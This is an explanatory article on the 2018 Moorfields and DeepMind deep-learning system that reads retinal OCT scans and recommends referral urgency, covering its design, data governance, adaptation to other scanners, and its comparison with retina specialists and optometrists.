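# The 2018 Moorfields and DeepMind system for reading retinal scans (De Fauw, Keane and colleagues)

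## The referral decision the system was built to make

The 2018 Moorfields and DeepMind system reads a three-dimensional scan of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and recommends how soon the patient should see a retina specialist. Jeffrey De Fauw of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google owns, and Pearse Keane, a consultant ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital, built it with colleagues from both institutions and from University College London. They described it in the journal *Nature Medicine* in August 2018. Keane had wanted such a program because Moorfields was taking more scans than its specialists could read promptly, and some of the patients waiting had sight that depended on treatment within weeks.

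### The scan and the disease

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) works much like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) give its resolution in living tissue as about 0.005 millimeters. Each of their scans covers a block roughly 6 millimeters square and 2.3 millimeters deep, which a clinician scrolls through slice by slice. Unlike a flat photograph of the back of the eye (a fundus photograph), an OCT slice shows the retina side on, in layers, so pockets of fluid appear as dark gaps and abnormal tissue underneath pushes the layers up into bumps.

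The macula, the central part of the retina, lies in the middle of the block. People need it for sharp color vision, and so for reading or recognizing a face. Some macular diseases take years to cause damage, but choroidal neovascularization (CNV) can cause it much faster. In CNV, new blood vessels grow from the choroid, the layer beneath the retina, and bleed and leak fluid until the macula scars.

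The best-known cause of CNV is age-related macular degeneration (AMD). About four in five people with AMD have the "dry" form, according to *Google DeepMind*, a patient Q&A page from Moorfields Eye Hospital. CNV distinguishes the "wet" form, which can come on very suddenly. Doctors treat it by injecting the eye with drugs that block a growth signal for blood vessels. The injections can preserve a patient's remaining sight, but they help far less once the macula has scarred. De Fauw and colleagues cite two earlier studies that linked delays in treating AMD to further vision loss.

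Experts therefore recommend that hospitals see and treat patients with suspected sight-threatening retinal disease within two weeks of the first symptoms. Moorfields acknowledges on the same page that hospitals often miss this target. The research summary in the Health Research Authority's *Exploring retinal pathology using deep learning and eye imaging* puts the average time to first treatment in busy clinics at more than two weeks.

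In a 2020 interview with Response-ability.tech, the ophthalmologist Pearse Keane used the case of his patient Elaine Manna to explain why fast treatment matters. She had lost the sight in her left eye to AMD before a good treatment existed. In 2012 or 2013 her optician suspected wet AMD in the other eye and told her to see a specialist urgently, but the appointment she was given was six weeks away. Keane said that if she had been his mother, he would have wanted her treated "in six days, not in six weeks". Manna did get into Moorfields in time, and she kept her sight.

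### The queue at Moorfields

DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) reports that Moorfields handles over 1,000 OCT scans a day, which is consistent with the hospital's own figure of more than 5,000 a week, assuming five working days. Scans are quick and safe to take, but few people are trained to read them. The NHS had already moved much of this work into "virtual" clinics, where expert clinicians use the scan and the clinical history to make a diagnosis and decide how soon each patient needs care.

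By Keane's count, Moorfields received 7,000 urgent referrals for possible wet AMD in 2016, but only 800 of those patients, about one in nine, had it. He gave one reason in an interview with Hillen (2016), *On a Quest to Find the Holy Grail of Imaging*. Practices outside the hospital may own an OCT machine, but the operator very often lacks the training to interpret the scan, so the practice refers the patient to a retina specialist if there is any doubt. Even an eye surgeon who specializes in the cornea might do the same. Each referral is sensible on its own, but together they lengthen the wait for patients who do have wet AMD. Keane had also noticed that younger people tended to push to be seen early, while older patients, who are more likely to have AMD, waited quietly and sometimes too long.

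Keane proposed using software to read the scans and move patients with disease that most threatened their sight to the front of the queue. Everyone else would still get an appointment, a few weeks later.

### Four categories and 53 diagnoses

The system's main output is one of four recommendations that Moorfields clinicians already used.

| Referral category | What puts a patient in it | Examples |
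| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | CNV from any cause | Wet AMD; severe short-sightedness; some inherited retinal diseases; inflammation at the back of the eye (posterior uveitis); a rupture of the choroid after an injury |
| Semi-urgent | Macular edema (fluid in or under the central retina) that needs referral | Diabetic eye disease; a blocked retinal vein; swelling after eye surgery; uveitis; radiation damage |
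| Routine | Any other macular disease that is not urgent | Uncomplicated central serous retinopathy; geographic atrophy (a late stage of dry AMD); rarer conditions such as macular telangiectasia type 2 |
| Observation only | None of the above | A normal retina |

Some diseases belong in more than one row. Central serous retinopathy, in which fluid seeps out of the choroid and lifts the retina, is routine on its own but urgent once new vessels have grown. The category depends more on what is happening in the macula than on the name of the disease. A patient with several conditions is referred according to the most urgent one.

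The worst mistake is to classify a case of CNV as "observation only". The hospital does not call back patients in that category, so the disease can go untreated until the patient notices and seeks help.

DeepMind announced that the system could make recommendations for "over 50" eye diseases. De Fauw and colleagues give the number as 53 diagnoses, chosen for their relevance to NHS referral routes. This figure describes the variety of patients whose scans the system sorts into the four referral categories, though a reader could easily mistake it for the number of diseases the system names. Besides the referral category, the system reports on only ten labels, namely "normal" and nine conditions such as CNV, macular edema and macular holes.

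The researchers left out conditions with fewer than ten cases and did not attempt diseases such as glaucoma, which damages a different part of the retina. They set the boundaries between categories to suit triage at Moorfields, so a clinic with different rules would have to change them.

### How a network learns, and how to mark it

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable values, often millions. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a scan, and produces other numbers, such as a probability for each referral category. The adjustable values start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a computer runs the network on an example for which clinicians have already supplied the answer, measures how far off the output was, and shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands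 of times with further examples. The examples and their answers form the training set. The 2018 system chains together two networks trained this way.

A network with millions of values can fit its training scans closely and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore count its mistakes on a test set, which contains scans only from patients whose scans were not used in training.

There are several ways to count referral errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 patients need an urgent referral. A reader of their scans marks 18 of those 20 as urgent, along with 4 of the other 80. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing an urgent referral who get one, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other patients who are not marked urgent, here 76 out of 80, or 95%. The error rate is the share of all patients placed in the wrong one of the four referral categories.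 It includes the 2 missed cases and the 4 false alarms. If the reader also confused "routine" and "semi-urgent" for 5 more patients, the error rate would be 11 out of 100, or 11%.

A reader who calls more scans urgent will miss fewer urgent cases but raise more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The error rate is weak in a different way, because it counts sending a CNV patient home the same as giving a healthy patient a routine appointment. Keane's figures for 2016 can't be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity. They cover only people who had been referred, so they don't show how many cases of wet AMD never reached the hospital.

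### How the work began, and on whose data

Keane, who had trained in Los Angeles in reading OCT scans, first looked without success for university researchers to work with. He told Jones (2025), in *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, that he then read a profile of DeepMind in *Wired* in July 2015, bought a one-month premium subscription to LinkedIn and wrote to Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's three founders, mentioning the 1,000 scans a day. DeepMind's account, in F1000's *DeepMind*, is that he contacted the company through its website. Either way, Suleyman and Keane met within days.

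Moorfields and DeepMind signed an agreement in 2016. DeepMind (2016) announced it that July, naming AMD and diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, as the targets. The project took on a wider range of macular disease later. The team also published its research plan that month, before running any experiments, according to Keane. A revised version of the plan, *Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (De Fauw, Keane and colleagues, 2017), describes about a million eye examinations from patients who attended Moorfields between January 2007 and January 2017. The 2018 system used only a small part of these. DeepMind was to receive the images along with the patients' age, diagnosis and treatment, and the model of the scanner.

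Moorfields staff removed identifying details before sending any data to DeepMind. When they checked their existing software, they found it could miss some details in a small number of datasets, so DeepMind staff helped them write a second script to delete the rest. Keane described further precautions to Response-ability.tech, such as recording a 114-year-old only as over 90 and withholding conditions so rare that the diagnosis might identify the patient. The contract barred DeepMind from linking the scans to other data or trying to identify anyone. DeepMind also agreed to destroy the data when the five-year agreement ended, though it could keep the algorithms. Moorfields remained free to share the same scans with others. It also received a cleaned and labeled research database and a promise of free use of the system for an initial five years if clinical trials validated it.

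Nobody asked the patients individually for consent, which UK rules generally did not require for research on de-identified records. Patients who objected could opt out by email. The Moorfields research office approved the work on anonymized data in October 2015. In June 2016 an NHS research ethics committee gave a favorable opinion on a second dataset, which links each patient's scans over time without naming the patient. The BBC's *Google's DeepMind to peek at NHS eye scans for disease analysis* reported one objection, from the technology journalist Gareth Corfield, who wrote to Moorfields that he had consented to the use of his data only for his own treatment.

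Tom, Keane and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology*, defend the opt-out. They argue that seeking consent for large historical collections is cumbersome or impossible, and that an opt-in would include only the most engaged patients, which could worsen racial bias in the resulting software. They concede that many patients support such research but want to be asked first, and that some risk of re-identification always remains, at least in theory. An opt-out also protects only people who have heard of it. Moorfields put up posters and ran notices on its waiting-room screens, but a patient could not withdraw from research already under way, because nobody could pick one person's scans out of an anonymized set. De Fauw and colleagues report that none of the patients who had opted out had a digital OCT scan from the study period, so the opt-out removed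 no one from the 2018 study.

For a separate kidney injury alert app, DeepMind received identifiable patient records from the Royal Free, another London NHS trust, without explicit consent or research approval, as Powles and Hodson (2017) documented in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. The UK data protection regulator ruled in ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the law when it handed over the data of about 1.6 million people. Moorfields, by contrast, removed identifiers before sharing its data, obtained research approval, and announced the work publicly with a way to opt out.

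## Building the system and adapting it to a second scanner

Two OCT scans can look different because the patients' eyes differ or because the scanners do. A worn component, a noisy signal or another manufacturer's image processing can change the picture of the same retina. A single network that goes straight from scan to referral has to learn both kinds of variation together. De Fauw and colleagues divided the work between two networks. A segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map that labels each point, for example as "fluid inside the retina". A classification network then uses only this map to choose a referral category. A hospital with a new scanner needs to retrain only the segmentation network, provided the retrained network produces much the same map of an eye as it would have from the old scanner's images.

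### From scan to tissue map

Most of the scans came from the Topcon 3D OCT-2000 scanner, which records 128 slices about 0.05 millimeters apart. Software first roughly halves the depth resolution, leaving a block of 448 by 512 by 128 points, or about 29 million.

The segmentation network is a version of the 3D U-Net, a design for biomedical images that Olaf Ronneberger, one of the paper's senior authors at DeepMind, helped invent. The network has two halves, which diagrams show as the arms of a U. The first half shrinks the image in steps, so that each remaining value summarizes a wider stretch of retina. The second half enlarges the result to the original size, and shortcuts between the halves restore fine detail lost in the shrinking. The network needs the wide view because a dark gap inside the retina means something different from one beneath it, and it needs the fine detail to locate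 the gap's edge.

The network takes in nine neighboring slices at a time, covering about 0.4 millimeters of retina, and labels only the middle one. Repeating this along the block produces the full map. For each point, the network calculates a probability for each of 15 classes, and the map shows the most probable one.

| Kind of class | Classes |
| --- | --- |
| Normal anatomy | The gel that fills the eye; the membrane at the back of the gel; the retina; the pigment epithelium (a thin layer beneath the retina); the choroid and other tissue below |
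| Signs of disease | A membrane on the retina's surface; fluid inside the retina; fluid beneath it; bright material beneath it; a pigment epithelium lifted by the deposits called drusen, by clear fluid, or by blood vessels and fibrous tissue |
| Image faults | Reflections of tissue from outside the frame; blank padding at the edge of a slice; gaps where the patient blinked |

Existing software did not distinguish the three kinds of lifted pigment epithelium, according to De Fauw and colleagues. The distinction matters for referral because blood vessels and fibrous tissue under the layer point to CNV, which is urgent, while drusen are the most common early sign of dry AMD.

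### Two sets of labels

Drawing these classes by hand on all 128 slices of a scan would take a specialist a very long time, so the team's ophthalmologists picked a few slices from each scan that best showed the disease and labeled only those. A senior colleague with more than ten years' experience then corrected the drawings. With about 3 slices labeled per scan, labeling the 877 training scans took roughly as much work as labeling every slice of 21 scans.

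Spreading the work this way was sensible because neighboring slices of one retina are largely alike, and 877 scans show far more varieties of disease than 21 could. The team added more variety by randomly bending the training images and altering their brightness. Some classes still had few examples. Clear fluid under the pigment epithelium appeared in only 58 of the 877 scans and made up 0.02% of the labeled points, whereas the choroid and the tissue around it made up 51%.

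The classification network needed many more scans but much simpler labels, consisting of a referral category and, where possible, a list of the conditions present. Its training set held 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. Software searched the clinical notes for labels, and trained ophthalmologists and optometrists reviewed the scans. Where hospital records showed treatment for CNV or macular edema, the team took the label from the record. For urgent and semi-urgent patients it used only scans from before treatment, because successful treatment removes the signs that the label describes.

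The trained segmentation network produced the tissue maps for these 14,884 scans, so nobody had to draw them by hand. The classification network then learned from the maps, including any mistakes they contained. About a third of the scans were urgent and only 9% were "observation only". All the patients had come to the hospital with symptoms that suggested macular disease, so healthy eyes were probably much rarer than in a high-street optometry practice.

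### From tissue map to recommendation

Before the second step, software shrinks the map from 448 by 512 by 128 points to 300 by 350 by 43, or about 4.5 million points. Otherwise, the classification network would not fit in the graphics processors' memory. The network is "densely connected": within each block of layers, every layer receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. De Fauw and colleagues found this design critical for training on such large three-dimensional inputs.

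The network returns 14 numbers. Four are the probabilities of the referral categories, which add up to 100%. The other ten are separate probabilities for named findings, because one eye can have several conditions:

- a normal retina
- CNV
- macular edema
- drusen
- geographic atrophy
- central serous retinopathy
- a full-thickness macular hole
- a partial-thickness macular hole
- traction on the macula from the gel inside the eye
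- a membrane on the retina's surface

The referral categories cover many diseases outside this list. A patient with macular telangiectasia type 2, for example, can correctly receive a "routine" recommendation, but the system has no output for that condition. The team's published results for drusen and surface membranes come from measuring how much of each the tissue map contains, not from the classification network.

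De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of each network. The copies learn from the same examples but start from different random values and receive the examples in a different order, so their outputs differ slightly. Each segmentation network makes a map of a new scan, and each classification network processes all five maps, giving 25 sets of predictions that the system averages. The system then adjusts the balance between the four referral categories, using factors the team had tuned on 993 separate scans, and recommends the category with the highest result. Averaging reduced the error rate compared with a single copy of each network, but adding a fifth copy of each made almost no difference.

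### Whether the tissue map was needed

The full system put 55 of 997 Topcon test patients in the wrong referral category, an error rate of 5.5%, comparable to that of the best retina specialists tested. To find out what the tissue map contributed, the team also trained a network to go directly from scan to referral. This network had nearly the same design as the classification network and used the same 14,884 scans and labels. Averaging the outputs of five copies also gave an error rate of 5.5%.

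De Fauw and colleagues take this result as support for their two-stage design, because the tissue map brings other advantages without reducing accuracy. But the result also weakens their argument that single networks typically need millions of labeled scans to cope with every combination of scanner and disease. Their own single network matched the two-stage system with fewer than 15,000 labeled scans and no hand-drawn slices. Since labeling tissue did not improve referrals for Topcon scans from Moorfields, the case for the map has to rest on what clinicians can learn from it and on how easily the system transfers to another scanner.

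### What a clinician can see

The team built a viewer that shows the recommendation and the probability of each finding alongside the volume of each tissue. It also maps the location and thickness of each tissue in a front view of the retina. A clinician can scroll through the slices and compare the original scan with the labels. One demonstration uses the scan of a 72-year-old woman who had noticed her vision becoming more distorted over four months. The map shows missing pigment epithelium, which is consistent with geographic atrophy, and a clinician can check the original scan to confirm that the layer is missing.

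The viewer can also switch between the five maps, which look much the same where the image is clear. Where it is blurred or the disease is hard to interpret, one map may label a patch as fluid and another as something else, so the patch flickers as the viewer cycles through them. The flicker shows a clinician where to look more carefully. If poor image quality has spoiled the maps altogether, the clinician can disregard the recommendation. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that software could use the differences between maps for automatic quality control, though they did not test this.

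Agreement between the maps is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. All five networks learned from the same drawings, so they can all make the same mistake, and the maps then show no flicker that would reveal it.

The map also doesn't explain the second step. A clinician can see that the system found fluid beneath the retina, but not how much that fluid counted towards an "urgent" recommendation, or whether another part of the map counted for more. If the map is right but the recommendation is wrong, the clinician can't tell why from the viewer. The clinician also sees a more detailed map than the classification network, which received a reduced version with less than a sixth of the points. De Fauw and colleagues present the design as a response to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a network reaches its answer, but it addresses that problem only for the first step.

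Reducing each point to a single label also discards information, such as how bright the tissue was. The loss seems not to have harmed these referral decisions, since the network working from the original scans did no better, but it could matter for other diseases. De Fauw and colleagues say that using the approach elsewhere might require a map with several labels per point, or a continuous measure of something like inflammation. They mention glaucoma and dementia, which affect the layer of nerve fibers that their map does not separate from the rest of the retina.

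### The Spectralis experiment

De Fauw and colleagues said that a benefit of using two stages was much quicker adaptation to other scanners. They tested this on Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis, the second most common OCT scanner at Moorfields for these examinations. They chose it partly because its images look so different from Topcon's, with higher contrast and a more clearly visible choroid. A Spectralis scan has only 49 slices, spaced about two and a half times as far apart as on the Topcon.

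The team first ran the system, unchanged, on Spectralis scans from 116 patients, and it put 46.6% of them in the wrong category. The segmentation network had labeled the sharper structures as extra layers of retina, so the classification network worked from incorrect maps. The five maps of each scan also differed widely, which in this case would have given a clinician using the viewer a clear warning.

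Ophthalmologists then labeled 527 slices from 152 other Spectralis scans, about as many slices as in 11 complete Spectralis scans. The team retrained the segmentation network on these together with the 877 Topcon scans. It also gave the network a separate set of input layers for each scanner, which can compensate for differences in appearance. Each scan passes through the layers for its own scanner and then through layers that both scanners share. The team left the classification network unchanged, and software resizes the finished Spectralis map to fit that network's input dimensions.

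After retraining, the system made 4 errors in the 116 patients, or 3.4%. Five retina specialists, who also had the clinical notes and a fundus photograph, made between two and four errors each on the same patients. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the system's error rate runs from 0.9% to 8.6%, so the system may have been better on Spectralis scans than on Topcon scans, or somewhat worse. The retraining clearly worked, because the whole interval is far below the 46.6% error rate before it.

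De Fauw and colleagues needed no new referral labels to train the system for the Spectralis, as they emphasize, but they used another 112 labeled Spectralis scans to choose the network's design and settings. Adapting the system therefore took 264 labeled scans, not counting the 116 in the test.

The team tested the single network only on Topcon scans, so nobody knows how badly it would have done on Spectralis scans or how many of them it would have needed to regain its accuracy. Retraining it would have required Spectralis scans with referral labels, but these labels are quicker to obtain than drawings, especially when they are already in the hospital's records. The experiment shows that the two-stage system can adapt to a new scanner with a modest amount of labeling, but not that a single network would have needed more.

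### A third scanner, and the limits of the test

The team also ran a small feasibility study with the Cirrus HD-OCT 5000, made by Carl Zeiss Meditec. Moorfields had only 61 suitable scans.

| Scanner | Hand-labeled scans used to train the segmentation network | Error rate before adaptation | Error rate after adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topcon 3D OCT-2000 | 877 | Not applicable | 5.5% (55 of 997) |
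| Heidelberg Spectralis | 152 more | 46.6% | 3.4% (4 of 116) |
| Zeiss Cirrus HD-OCT 5000 | 6 more | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The original system had a lower error rate on Cirrus scans than on Spectralis scans, which supports the team's view that the Spectralis was the harder test. Training with six labeled Cirrus scans then reduced the error rate to 9.8%, which is still well above the Topcon figure. That improvement amounts to four fewer errors on 61 scans. The result is an encouraging sign that a similar scanner might need little labeling, but the test was too small to show much more.

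Every scan in these experiments came from Moorfields, so the system did not have to handle another hospital's patients, staff or scanning habits. It did have to handle differences between machines of the same model, because the Topcon and Spectralis scans came from 37 machines at 32 Moorfields sites in and around London. De Fauw and colleagues call the tissue map "device-independent", but the system did not work well on either new scanner until someone had labeled scans from it. The classification network, trained on almost 15,000 referral labels, did carry over unchanged.

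Another hospital could not simply repeat the procedure for its own equipment, because the team did not release its code, which relied on proprietary Google components. The team did describe the networks in enough detail for others to rebuild them.

### Newer models and the same problem

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the need for labels by pretraining a network on large numbers of unlabeled scans. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *OCTCube-M*, used 26,605 Spectralis scans. They divided each scan into small cubes, hid 90% of the cubes and trained the network to fill in what was missing. A network can learn a good deal about the retina's structure this way before anyone supplies a diagnosis. Liu, Xu and colleagues then trained it further, with labels, for each task.

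Liu and colleagues tested OCTCube on two other makes of scanner. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms. Compared with the stronger version of RETFound, an earlier model pretrained on two-dimensional retinal images, OCTCube scored 4.3% higher at detecting diabetes from Topcon scans and 8% higher at detecting glaucoma from Zeiss scans. Neither task involved referral, so these figures can't be compared with the 3.4% for the Spectralis. The team had also trained the model on labeled scans from the same Topcon and Zeiss machines before testing it. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in April 2026, and Wegorzewska (2026) still described the system as experimental in *New AI tools could help eye doctors diagnose retinal disease faster*.

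In *Multimodal foundation model and benchmark for comprehensive retinal OCT image analysis*, Morano, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) note that the available pretrained eye models lack extensive validation, especially for segmentation, the task of mapping tissue. Recent work on segmentation suggests that the difficulty De Fauw and colleagues had in 2018 with a second scanner persists. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) describes a network that learned to map disease features from both labeled and unlabeled scans. When its developers trained it only on Spectralis scans and tested it on other makes, its best version reached a Dice score of 0.45, where 0 means no overlap with the human map and 1 means a perfect match. The network did better than the methods they compared it with, but they called the problem unsolved. In November 2026, *AA-OCTSeg* still listed differences between scanners and the shortage of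 labeled scans from different machines among the main obstacles to mapping the retina automatically.

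## Testing it against retina specialists and optometrists

To compare the system's 5.5% error rate with that of clinicians, De Fauw and colleagues gave the same 997 Topcon test cases to eight experts at Moorfields.

### How the comparison worked

The patients had come to Moorfields with disturbed vision between June 2012 and January 2017, and the team had used none of their scans in training. The test used only the scan from each patient's referral. There were 252 urgent cases, 230 semi-urgent, 266 routine and 249 observation only. The team calculated that 553 patients would have been enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity to within five percentage points.

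Graders set the reference standard by reviewing each patient's full records, including everything that happened after the scan, to determine the final diagnosis and the referral that would have been best. None of the graders took part as readers. This standard is better than a second opinion on the same scan because later visits and treatment can settle a question that the scan leaves open. However, hospital clinicians wrote those later records with the original scan available to them, so a mistake that nobody noticed could end up in the reference standard.

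Four of the eight readers were consultant retina specialists with 11.5 to 21 years of experience. The other four were optometrists with specialist training in OCT and retinal disease and 2.5 to 15 years of experience. The optometrists worked in a leading eye hospital, so their results cannot be taken as typical of community optometrists.

Each expert read all 997 cases twice, in random order, at least a week apart. For the first reading they had only the OCT scan. For the second they also had a fundus photograph, the patient's age, gender and ethnicity, and, where available, a measurement of eyesight and a short clinical summary. The system received only the scan. Because every expert did the scan-only reading first, some of their improvement on the second may have come from having seen the scans before.

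### What the system and the experts got wrong

Working from the scans alone, the two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. They made 12 and 13 more mistakes than the system, which made 55, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other six experts did significantly worse than the system. The experts did considerably better once they had the extra information.

| What the experts had | Not significantly different from the system | Significantly worse than the system |
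| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan only | 2 retina specialists | 2 retina specialists, 4 optometrists |
| Scan, fundus photograph and notes | 3 retina specialists, 2 optometrists | 1 retina specialist, 2 optometrists |

The second row is closer to clinical practice, where a specialist would normally have the notes. It supports the claim that the system was as good as the best experts, but not that it was better than experts in general. However, the system reached this level without information that the experts clearly found useful.

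For the most important decision, whether a case was urgent, the team also plotted sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. Each expert has two points on this plot, one for each reading. The system's results form a curve, because it gives a probability and the user can set the cut-off anywhere. The area under the curve was 99.21%, which means that, given one random urgent patient and one random non-urgent patient, the system gives the urgent patient the higher probability of being urgent more than 99 times out of 100. With the scans alone, the two best specialists again matched the system and the other six experts did worse.

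The system did not send any of the 252 urgent patients to "observation only", the error that could leave CNV untreated. This is reassuring, but 252 patients are too few to show that it never would. Even if the system made this error in 1.2% of urgent patients, a sample of this size would include no such errors about one time in twenty.

One of the difficult cases was an 84-year-old man whose reference diagnosis was geographic atrophy, which calls for a routine referral. The system detected the atrophy but recommended an urgent referral because CNV might also be present. Its tissue map showed bright material under the retina, which De Fauw and colleagues say suggests earlier CNV. The recommendation counted as an error, though many clinicians might prefer an overly urgent referral to one that isn't urgent enough.

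All eight experts agreed in only 63.5% of cases, even when they had all the information. De Fauw and colleagues cite this as evidence that consensus is hard to reach. The figure sounds worse than it is because a single dissenter breaks the agreement. If eight readers were each as accurate as the system and made their mistakes independently, they would all be right together only about 64% of the time.

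The team also tested how well the system recognized its ten named findings. The area under the curve was above 99% for seven of them and lowest for traction on the macula (97.95%), drusen (97.42%) and membranes on the retina's surface (96.63%). For every finding except CNV, the standard was a majority vote of the same eight experts, this time using all the information. De Fauw and colleagues point out that this vote biases the comparison against the system, since each expert helped to set the standard. These results also can't show the system to be better than the panel, because anything it noticed that most of the experts had missed would count as an error.

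### Counting errors by the harm they do

The error rate counts all mistakes equally, so the team also assigned penalty points to each kind of mistake. For a patient with CNV, the points roughly equal the number of weeks the wrong category would delay treatment. Sending such a patient to "observation only" gets the maximum of 100 points, because the hospital would not call the patient back. The team set the other penalties relative to these, and always penalized underestimating a patient's disease more than overestimating it.

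The system's average penalty score across all 997 patients was lower than any expert's. De Fauw and colleagues conclude that the system had not achieved its low error rate by missing diseases that threaten sight. Sending one CNV patient to "observation only" would have added 0.1 points to the average, so avoiding that error altogether helped the system's score.

The system had an advantage here because its developers had tuned the balance between the four referral categories on 993 separate scans, with the penalties in mind. One version gave equal weight to two tables, one that gave every kind of error the same penalty and one that contained the penalty points. A second version used only the penalty points, which lowered the score further. The experts made the referral decisions they thought right. Some of them might have scored better if they had known that an unnecessary urgent referral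 would add few penalty points.

The penalties also reflect harm to the individual patient, not to other patients who are waiting. An unnecessary urgent appointment does little harm to the person who gets it, but Keane had approached DeepMind because thousands of such referrals were delaying the patients who did have wet AMD. A hospital with that problem might want to set higher penalties for false alarms. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that future versions could account for the harm of unnecessary investigations and for patients' quality of life.

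### Moving the cut-off

For yes-or-no findings such as macular edema, the team rescaled the system's output with a simple formula:

p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q))

Here q is the averaged output of the networks, p is the rescaled value and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the team chose separately for each finding. The system reports the finding as present when p passes 50%. Suppose q is 0.3 and a is 0.7. The top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the bottom is 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so p is 0.5, which is exactly at the cut-off. If a is 0.5, p equals q. A larger a makes the system report the finding at lower values of q, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

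The team chose the value of *a* that gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on the 993 scans. They didn't use accuracy because most of the findings are uncommon. For example, only 46 of the 997 test patients had a full-thickness macular hole, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time without ever finding one. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, for an average of only 50%.

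Rescaling does not change how the system ranks patients, so the area under the curve stays the same. It does change what the percentage means. A value of 50% marks the best cut-off by the team's measure, but does not necessarily mean that half the patients with that value have the disease. De Fauw and colleagues call the unscaled outputs "pseudo-probabilities", but DeepMind told the public that the percentage attached to a recommendation lets clinicians "assess the system's confidence in its analysis". A clinician who took the percentage literally could be misled unless someone had first checked it against real outcomes.

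Ross King, a professor of machine intelligence at the University of Manchester, raised a similar objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two papers on deep-learning analyses of CT scans*, a collection of comments for journalists. He wrote that neural networks don't necessarily estimate probabilities well, so he found it "somewhat misleading" to say that the system's output could be optimized to penalize different errors. The low penalty scores show that the tuning worked on these patients. His objection matters more for a clinic with a different mix of disease, where the same factors may no longer be suitable.

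### Weak points in the design

The study was retrospective. The team used old scans, and the system's recommendations affected nobody's care. De Fauw and colleagues argue that a reference standard built from later records can only exist in retrospect, which is a good reason to start with old scans. But the results can't show whether patients would have been seen sooner or kept more of their sight, and the team says the next step is to look for such evidence in a randomized controlled trial.

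The team also did not test an expert working with the system, although they expected clinicians to use it that way. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, warned in the same collection about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. A specialist might correct some of the system's 55 errors, or might defer to it and repeat them, and the comparison does not show which is more likely.

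The team excluded unreadable scans from the test, on the grounds that a clinic would normally retake them. This probably made little difference, because it removed only three cases and other poor scans stayed in. The team also excluded scans that nobody could diagnose, which is more worrying. A clinic can't know in advance which patients these will be, and they are likely to present some of the hardest referral decisions. In a clinic, the system would also have to make referral decisions for patients with the rare conditions that the team left out, and the test doesn't show how well it would do so.

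The proportion of urgent recommendations that are right also depends on how many patients need urgent referral. About a quarter of the test patients did, far more than an optometrist would expect among ordinary customers. If a hypothetical system had a sensitivity and a specificity of 96% for urgent referral, then among 1,000 patients of whom 250 were urgent, it would correctly flag 240 and raise 30 false alarms, so 89% of its urgent recommendations would be right. Among 1,000 people of whom only 25 were urgent, the same system would correctly flag 24 and raise 39 false alarms, so only 38% would be right.

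Moorfields supplied the scans, the experts and the referral rules, which the experts already followed. De Fauw and colleagues answer that the hospital's sites serve varied populations, and that earlier studies had often tested only for AMD and excluded patients with other diseases. This makes their test more realistic than earlier ones, but it does not replace a test elsewhere. Nasir Rajpoot, a computer scientist at the University of Warwick, told the Science Media Centre that larger international trials at several centers would have to reproduce the results before the system was used more widely. The paper discloses that Keane and three other authors were paid contractors of DeepMind, which is another reason for outsiders to test the system.

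Outsiders could not easily test the system themselves because the code and scans are not public, although researchers may apply to Moorfields for the scans. A network rebuilt from the paper's description would be a new system with its own errors, so its results would not confirm the original's.

King had wanted a comparison with other kinds of machine learning. He noted that 14,884 training scans, which the paper presents as a small number, would be a lot in most applications, and that a human doctor would probably need far fewer. The only other approach the team tested was a single neural network of its own. The study therefore doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the system and the experts.

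The statistical test has a flaw that probably worked against the system. The team treated each reader's error count as if it came from a separate group of patients, although all the readers had read the same 997 scans. A paired test would look only at the scans that one reader got right and the other got wrong. For example, if the system made 55 errors and a specialist made 67, with 50 in common, the system alone would be wrong on 5 patients and the specialist alone on 17. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, yet the team's test finds no significant difference between 55 errors and 67. If the readers tended to make errors on the same difficult scans, the six significant results would probably hold in a paired test, and the system might even prove better than the two specialists it appeared to match.

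### How the results were received

DeepMind announced on August 13, 2018 that the system could interpret scans from routine practice "with unprecedented accuracy". In the same announcement, it called the results early and said the research would have to become a product and go through clinical trials and regulatory approval. Moorfields Eye Hospital told patients that it was "still early days".

The hospital's press release, reproduced in WAEH's *Artificial intelligence as good as top experts at detecting eye diseases* (2018), made the bolder claim that the system could make the correct referral decision "for over 50 eye diseases with 94% accuracy". The 94% is derived from the 5.5% error rate, so it refers to the four referral categories. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Artificial intelligence as good as experts at detecting eye diseases* (2018) repeated the figures of 50 diseases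 and 94%, and welcomed the research as a way to help hospitals manage their clinics. Digital Health's *DeepMind AI system ‘able to identify eye diseases and make referrals’* (2018) reported more precisely that the system identified ten features of eye disease and recommended a referral.

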